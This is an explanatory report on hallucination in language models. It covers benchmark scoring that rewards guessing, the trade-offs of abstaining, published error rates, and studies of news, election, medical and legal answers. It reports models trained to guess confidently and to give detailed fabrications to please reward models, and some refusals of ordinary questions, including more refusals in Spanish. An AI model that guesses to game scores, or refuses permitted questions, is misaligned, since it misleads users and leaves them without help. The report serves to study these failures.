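Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

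If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, so the model should abstain. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

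OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table's last two columns, calculated from OpenAI's figures, show how many points each model would have earned per 100 questions if wrong answers carried a penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
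|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, o4-mini scores far lower, and both models score below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

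The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but doesn't measure how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. If they score long, confident answers above accurate ones, the language model learns to supply detailed fabrications.

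### Does abstention remove the floor?

A language model could in principle avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training alone. They imagine a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ because its output wouldn't resemble its training text, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

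The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", is easy to misread. Calibration there concerns how often a model writes certain statements compared with how often they occur in text, not the confidence it states to a customer. A model that admits ignorance about obscure birthdays can still be right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. A vendor therefore can't argue that its product has to hallucinate because its stated confidence is well calibrated.

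Giving up calibration doesn't by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability. More training data alone doesn't solve this. Their proof keeps the assumption that unseen truths and unseen falsehoods look alike, so it has little bearing on questions that a model can work out by reasoning.

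A model that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer errors, but it also withholds some right answers. At the extreme, *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that never answers never hallucinates. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

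The loss was large because the simulated model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71. The loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions. It would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which they considered far beyond any current method. DeepSeek Flash reached that level in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

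Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, prefer that an unsure model hedge its answer rather than state it flatly or abstain. They would redefine hallucination as *confident* error, so a wrong answer introduced by "I'm not sure, but" would no longer count. To be useful, a hedge would have to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer, for example by appearing when the model would probably answer differently if asked again. Hedging could help users by keeping the right answers that abstention discards. But a vendor that adopted the new definition could make misleading comparisons, reporting fewer hallucinations while its model made just as many false statements. Some errors would also still be stated confidently, since models often repeat the same mistake.

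### Search, long answers and reasoning

Search tools can help with facts that appeared only once in training, or never. A person's birthday, for example, may be on a web page that the model can read before it answers. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has read, because the model could check its answer against the text.

A model that can search can still fail to find an answer, and ordinary scoring then still rewards a guess. Yona and colleagues write that a model has to recognize its own uncertainty both to decide when to search and to weigh what it finds against what it learned in training. They report that current search agents lack this awareness and use their tools more than they need to.

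The theory does not fit long answers well. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural for a text such as a biography. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A vendor could describe the same model as 98% accurate or as wrong in nearly half of such answers.

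The general bound allows any definition of error, so it also applies to reasoning mistakes, but the floor from one-off facts does not. Kalai and colleagues attribute many reasoning mistakes to a model that is poorly suited to the task, which developers can fix. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model reads tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

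Reasoning helps less with facts that a model never learned. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucination or made models less likely to abstain. This isn't inevitable. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before answering, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI's clearest published result is its comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. From the first model to the second, the share of wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points and the share of right answers by two. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

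An experiment with a simpler method gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their research, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". The table shows the effect, with figures for wrong answers that are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point.

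| | Right, before | Right, with check | Wrong, before | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced errors by a third to two-thirds, but also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that cares mainly about its place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

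Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With this scoring, systems with a consistency check scored better than models alone at every penalty they tried, including zero, where the check picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though their instructions included the scoring rule.

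Training can also directly reward models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

Scoring has changed less. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess is worth making only above 50% confidence. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Accuracy is still often the main figure reported for SimpleQA, contrary to its designers' intentions. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

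### How the developer's choices affect accuracy claims

A vendor can foresee that a general-purpose model will get some answers wrong, and can partly predict which ones. Obscure facts that rarely appear in the training text are an obvious risk. The theory doesn't prove that a finished product has to make these errors, but avoiding them means declining many questions the model would have answered correctly. A vendor that advertises both an answer to every question and no hallucinations is therefore making a claim it has good reason to doubt.

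How often the product errs depends partly on how confident the developer requires the model to be before it answers. No single threshold suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. Setting a low threshold differs from choosing to state a particular falsehood, which matters in law, but the developer is still choosing to let customers see more falsehoods.

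The *Nature* article reports a test of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. With no instructions about scoring, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. When the researchers told it to always make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, or about ten extra wrong answers for every extra right one.

OpenAI could therefore truthfully advertise GPT-5-mini as making far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly without special instructions. It could also truthfully call GPT-5-mini more accurate, since GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, when both were instructed to guess. But no customer would get both advantages at once, because the instruction that made GPT-5-mini more accurate also raised its error rate to about the same level as o4-mini's.

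## How often do current models get facts wrong?

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found error rates for AI models ranging from under 1% to 90%. The lowest is the share of individual claims in ChatGPT-style replies that were wrong, and the highest is the share of chatbot answers about elections that had any problem with accuracy, bias or sourcing. No model has a single "hallucination rate", because the figure depends on which questions the testers ask, whether the model can search the web or decline to answer, and whether the testers count wrong claims, wrong answers or answers with any problem.

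### Several rates from the same answers

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in subjects such as business, health, law and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to penalize wrong guesses (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

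Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on the current version of the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

Anthropic could accurately say that the model was wrong on 12% of the questions. But Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. This means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it says something false more often than not. Someone who took 57% for the share of questions it got wrong would overestimate that share nearly fivefold.

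Using a different rate can also reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions. The last two columns are calculated from those results and are approximate.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
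| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Gemini's answers were more likely to be right, but it almost never indicated that it didn't know an answer. Google and Anthropic could each show their own model ahead by citing different columns.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, 8%. This means that, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 8% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 92%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, at a medium reasoning setting.

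Safety refusals also make error rates harder to measure. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes a question to another model when Claude Fable 5 refuses it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The Fable 5.2 results on AA-Omniscience also come from a setup with a fallback, so they may include answers from a second model.

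### How recall has improved

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Later leaders did much better. The table shows three of them, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
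|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2. The real improvement is probably larger, because before testing Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than GPT-5.5, and it guesses wrongly on a smaller share of the rest.

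These questions are deliberately difficult, so a 12% error rate on them doesn't predict how often the same model will get a recipe wrong. They also test recall, and a customer who uses web search may get better answers to obscure questions, or worse ones if the search turns up a bad source.

### Error rates on real ChatGPT traffic

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI measured errors on questions closer to what customers ask by checking the factual claims in responses to real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing enabled.

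| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

On realistic questions, the share of responses with a major error fell by 44% from GPT-4o to the fast version of GPT-5, and by 78% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Part of the 44% drop may be because the fast version made about 16% fewer claims per response, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

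The response figures leave out minor errors. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, and 4.5% of them were incorrect. If those errors were spread at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster in the same responses, so the actual share is probably lower, but it could still be several times the 4.8% of responses that OpenAI reported as having major errors.

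OpenAI later published quite different figures for the same model. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 7.3% of its responses had a major error. The share of incorrect claims had fallen to a quarter of the August 2025 figure, while the share of responses with a major error had risen by half. A change in the prompts or the grading explains this better than a change in the model, because the two rates moved in opposite directions. Comparing GPT-4o's 20.6% with a figure from the later test would therefore not be a reliable measure of progress.

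Comparisons within the later test are safer. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor, with 1.5% of claims incorrect and a major error in 8.8% of responses. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 0.8% and 5.8%. A vendor could use the first rate to describe GPT-5.2 as more than 99% accurate, although about one response in 17 contained a major error. OpenAI used an AI model with web access to grade the answers, so grader errors affect both rates.

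OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). The reduction was 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Like the "40% higher" that OpenAI advertised for GPT-4, these percentages are relative, so a customer can't work out from them how many errors remain.

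### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average error rate also doesn't show whether a model will get the same thing right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

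Kelly and colleagues at Google asked 18 models each question six times, without search or other tools. From the results they calculated the chance that a model would be right on a single try, and the chance that it would be right on all 16 tries if asked each of the four questions in a group four times.

| | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
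| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they were right on all 16 tries only 86% of the time. The differences between models also grew when all 16 tries had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16. Refusals account for some of the larger gap. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on all 16.

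GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. If the errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have been right on all 16 tries for only about 70% of questions, and it did much better than that. This concentration makes the model more consistent, but it also means that asking again would rarely expose a mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

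These scores are a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most commonly miscounted objects and misjudged positions, rather than mistakes about facts in the usual sense. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-try measure. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the final set's original questions correctly even though Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any that fewer than three out of four people solved.

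Scores also depend on the reasoning setting a customer chooses. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score over 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and on math and rule-following questions it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A buyer who chooses the cheaper setting therefore can't rely on a score measured with more reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues also used an AI model to check the wrong answers for expressions of doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, so most errors came without a warning. The researchers didn't count hedges in right answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedge from Claude is a useful sign of error.

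### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest study of AI answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the responses consumers would see from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses.

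The 45% figure counts AI responses about the news that had any significant issue, not only factual errors. According to the announcement, as reprinted by Library Learning Space, 31% of responses had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. The two add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of responses had both. Subtracting the 20% from the 45% leaves 25% of responses with a significant issue but no major accuracy issue.

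Sourcing faults still matter to readers who want to check a claim and to news organizations credited with things they never reported. But these faults are different from false statements, and they explain much of the gap between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. Results had improved somewhat since then, but error levels remained high. In its 2025 announcement, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's report on an EBU event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still used the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that have since changed models several times, so a critic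 who quotes 45% as the current rate has only weak evidence for it.

### Questions about voting

More recent evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Voting rules are a hard test. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that was right two years ago may now cause someone to miss a deadline.

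Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into going to the polls on the wrong day.

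Error rates varied more between products than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave equal numbers of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

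NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which lets other software use the model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit told NPR that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

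Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since most voters would use the website or the app. The internal comparison weakens the objection, but it can't settle the question until outsiders see the data. Even if Anthropic is right, the one-in-three rate would concern companies that build products on Claude through the API. The result also shows how poorly one test predicts another, because Anthropic's best model leads AA-Omniscience while Claude did worst on this test.

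The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate that counts only wrong statements would not include these cases.

Other election studies from 2026 reported much higher figures. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covers another study of answers to voting questions, and *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides.

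| Reported by | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | Incomplete or outdated information | nearly a third |
| Bloomberg | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Wilkins | Wrong basic information in a voter guide | up to 48% |
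| Bloomberg | A failure of accuracy, bias or source selection | 90% |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. A voter guide contains many facts, any of which could be wrong, while an incomplete answer may contain no false statement. Even within the Forum AI study, the rate rises from 36% to 90% once bias and the choice of sources also count. A vendor and a critic could therefore cite very different figures from this table and both describe them honestly.

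On everyday questions, models more often give outdated or inconsistent answers than wildly invented ones. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found reliable, accurate answers to many of them. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied to all four. Some also changed their answers from day to day.

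### Fewer errors per answer, but more answers

Error rates have fallen most clearly where testers put the same questions to successive models, as in OpenAI's production figures, but they haven't fallen everywhere. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

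A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these falsehoods and passed them on less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This test used different claims from the earlier one, so it can't show how far the 35% has fallen.

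The total number of errors also depends on how many people ask questions. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share of people who use AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. If each user asked as many questions as before, errors per answer would have to fall by 30% to keep the total constant. The improvement from GPT-4o to the fast version of GPT-5 would be enough, but the one from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had 21% fewer responses with a major error, would not.

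Another survey, by the regulator Ofcom, suggests even wider use. It found that one in five people in Britain now use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). At that scale, even low error rates produce many errors. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error, that is 58,000 in every million.

More errors in total don't necessarily leave people worse informed, since they might have found the same mistakes elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied people who used chatbots to look up political issues around the UK's 2024 election. Their knowledge increased about as much as that of people who used ordinary search engines. But this is an average over many topics and people, so it doesn't rule out harm to an individual voter who gets the wrong registration deadline.

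## Do good test scores carry over to medicine, law and other work?

Models often do worse in practice than on tests. Most of the error rates so far describe only the text a model writes, but the result for a patient, lawyer or employer also depends on what people ask, what they notice in the reply and how much error the work allows. In a medical trial, models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full case description, but people who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time.

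### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers registered the design and analysis plan in advance and collected the data between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

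Participants received one or two of these scenarios at random. They had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each ask one model for help: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

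The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
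| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. If the model users succeeded 34.5% of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of those responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

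The table shows that, on average, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the models' answers when they worked alone, 69% of the conversations, and less than 35% of the participants' answers. Gaps in the models' medical knowledge explain only the 5% of cases that the models missed when working alone. If the conversations stayed the same, better medical knowledge would therefore barely increase how often participants named a relevant condition. It could help more with the course of action, which the models often got wrong even when given the whole scenario.

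Part of the loss in conversation came from incomplete questions. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only some of the relevant information. Seven of those participants added symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the rest, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

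The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Two participants seemed to judge the model as they would a person. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor reason to trust a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

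The scoring may exaggerate the gap. A response counted as a success if it named at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had more chances to succeed, and participants wrote short ones. With this scoring, 95% also overstates the models' diagnostic ability, because a patient who receives three suggestions, one of them right, still has to work out which one it is.

Two common ways to test medical models would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues picked 236 exam-style questions on the same conditions from the medical benchmark MedQA. In several scenarios, users scored below 20% even though the model scored above 80% on the matching questions. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in each scenario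 were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants worked from written scenarios about common conditions and weren't ill or frightened themselves, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using those models will also do better. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a benchmark score can't support a claim about what patients will achieve, but it doesn't tell us much about how much today's products help them.

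Critics, like vendors, can misread these figures. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, cites the trial and alleges that laypeople who use AI "are misdiagnosed by the AI just as often" as they misdiagnose themselves. But the trial measured the participants' answers, not the models' diagnoses. It supports the narrower criticism that access to a knowledgeable model did not help people judge their symptoms better.

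### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Lawyers can check an answer more easily than patients can, and legal publishers designed their AI tools to make checking easier. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a database for relevant documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's research tool.

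*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams; 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong, and they marked every answer by hand.

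They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An accurate answer was correct and had valid citations for its main claims. An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without citations. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and leaves out incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as share of complete answers |
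|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Marking the answers required judgment, and when another expert independently marked a sample of 48, the marks matched 85% of the time.

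GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools did better, but the comparison overstates their advantage because GPT-4 had no database to search and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Such instructions can sharply raise a model's error rate, as the experiment with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA showed.

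LexisNexis's claim was true only in a very narrow sense. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named and linked to a real case, but another judge had written the opinion. A lawyer who only checked that the link worked would have found nothing wrong. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

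Searching a database addresses only some causes of error. Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. Faulty reasoning was the more common problem in Westlaw's tool, where it contributed to 61%. The tool often found helpful documents and then misread them, for example by attributing a defendant's statement to the court. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. Both tools handled false premises well and often corrected them, so trick questions don't explain the error rates.

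### The vendors' objections and later tests

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's research tool. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not intended to do, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. The objection was reasonable, because Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains why so many of its answers were incomplete.

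But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' several requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024). The company granted access after the study came out, and the researchers published a revised version about a week after the first. The Westlaw tool, which Thomson Reuters had recommended, gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

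LexisNexis used the first version of the study as publicity, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product "significantly outperforms" the one from Thomson Reuters. The comparison was accurate, but the study also found that Lexis+ AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to about one question in six.

Magesh and colleagues also answered the criticism that their questions were harder than everyday ones. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved hallucination, as advertised, and were not trying to estimate the error rate in ordinary legal work, which only the vendors have the data to measure. Hard questions are fair for that purpose because a promise of no hallucinations covers them too. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Steven Lerner, a legal technology reporter, that companies making such claims have a responsibility "to actually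 provide evidence."

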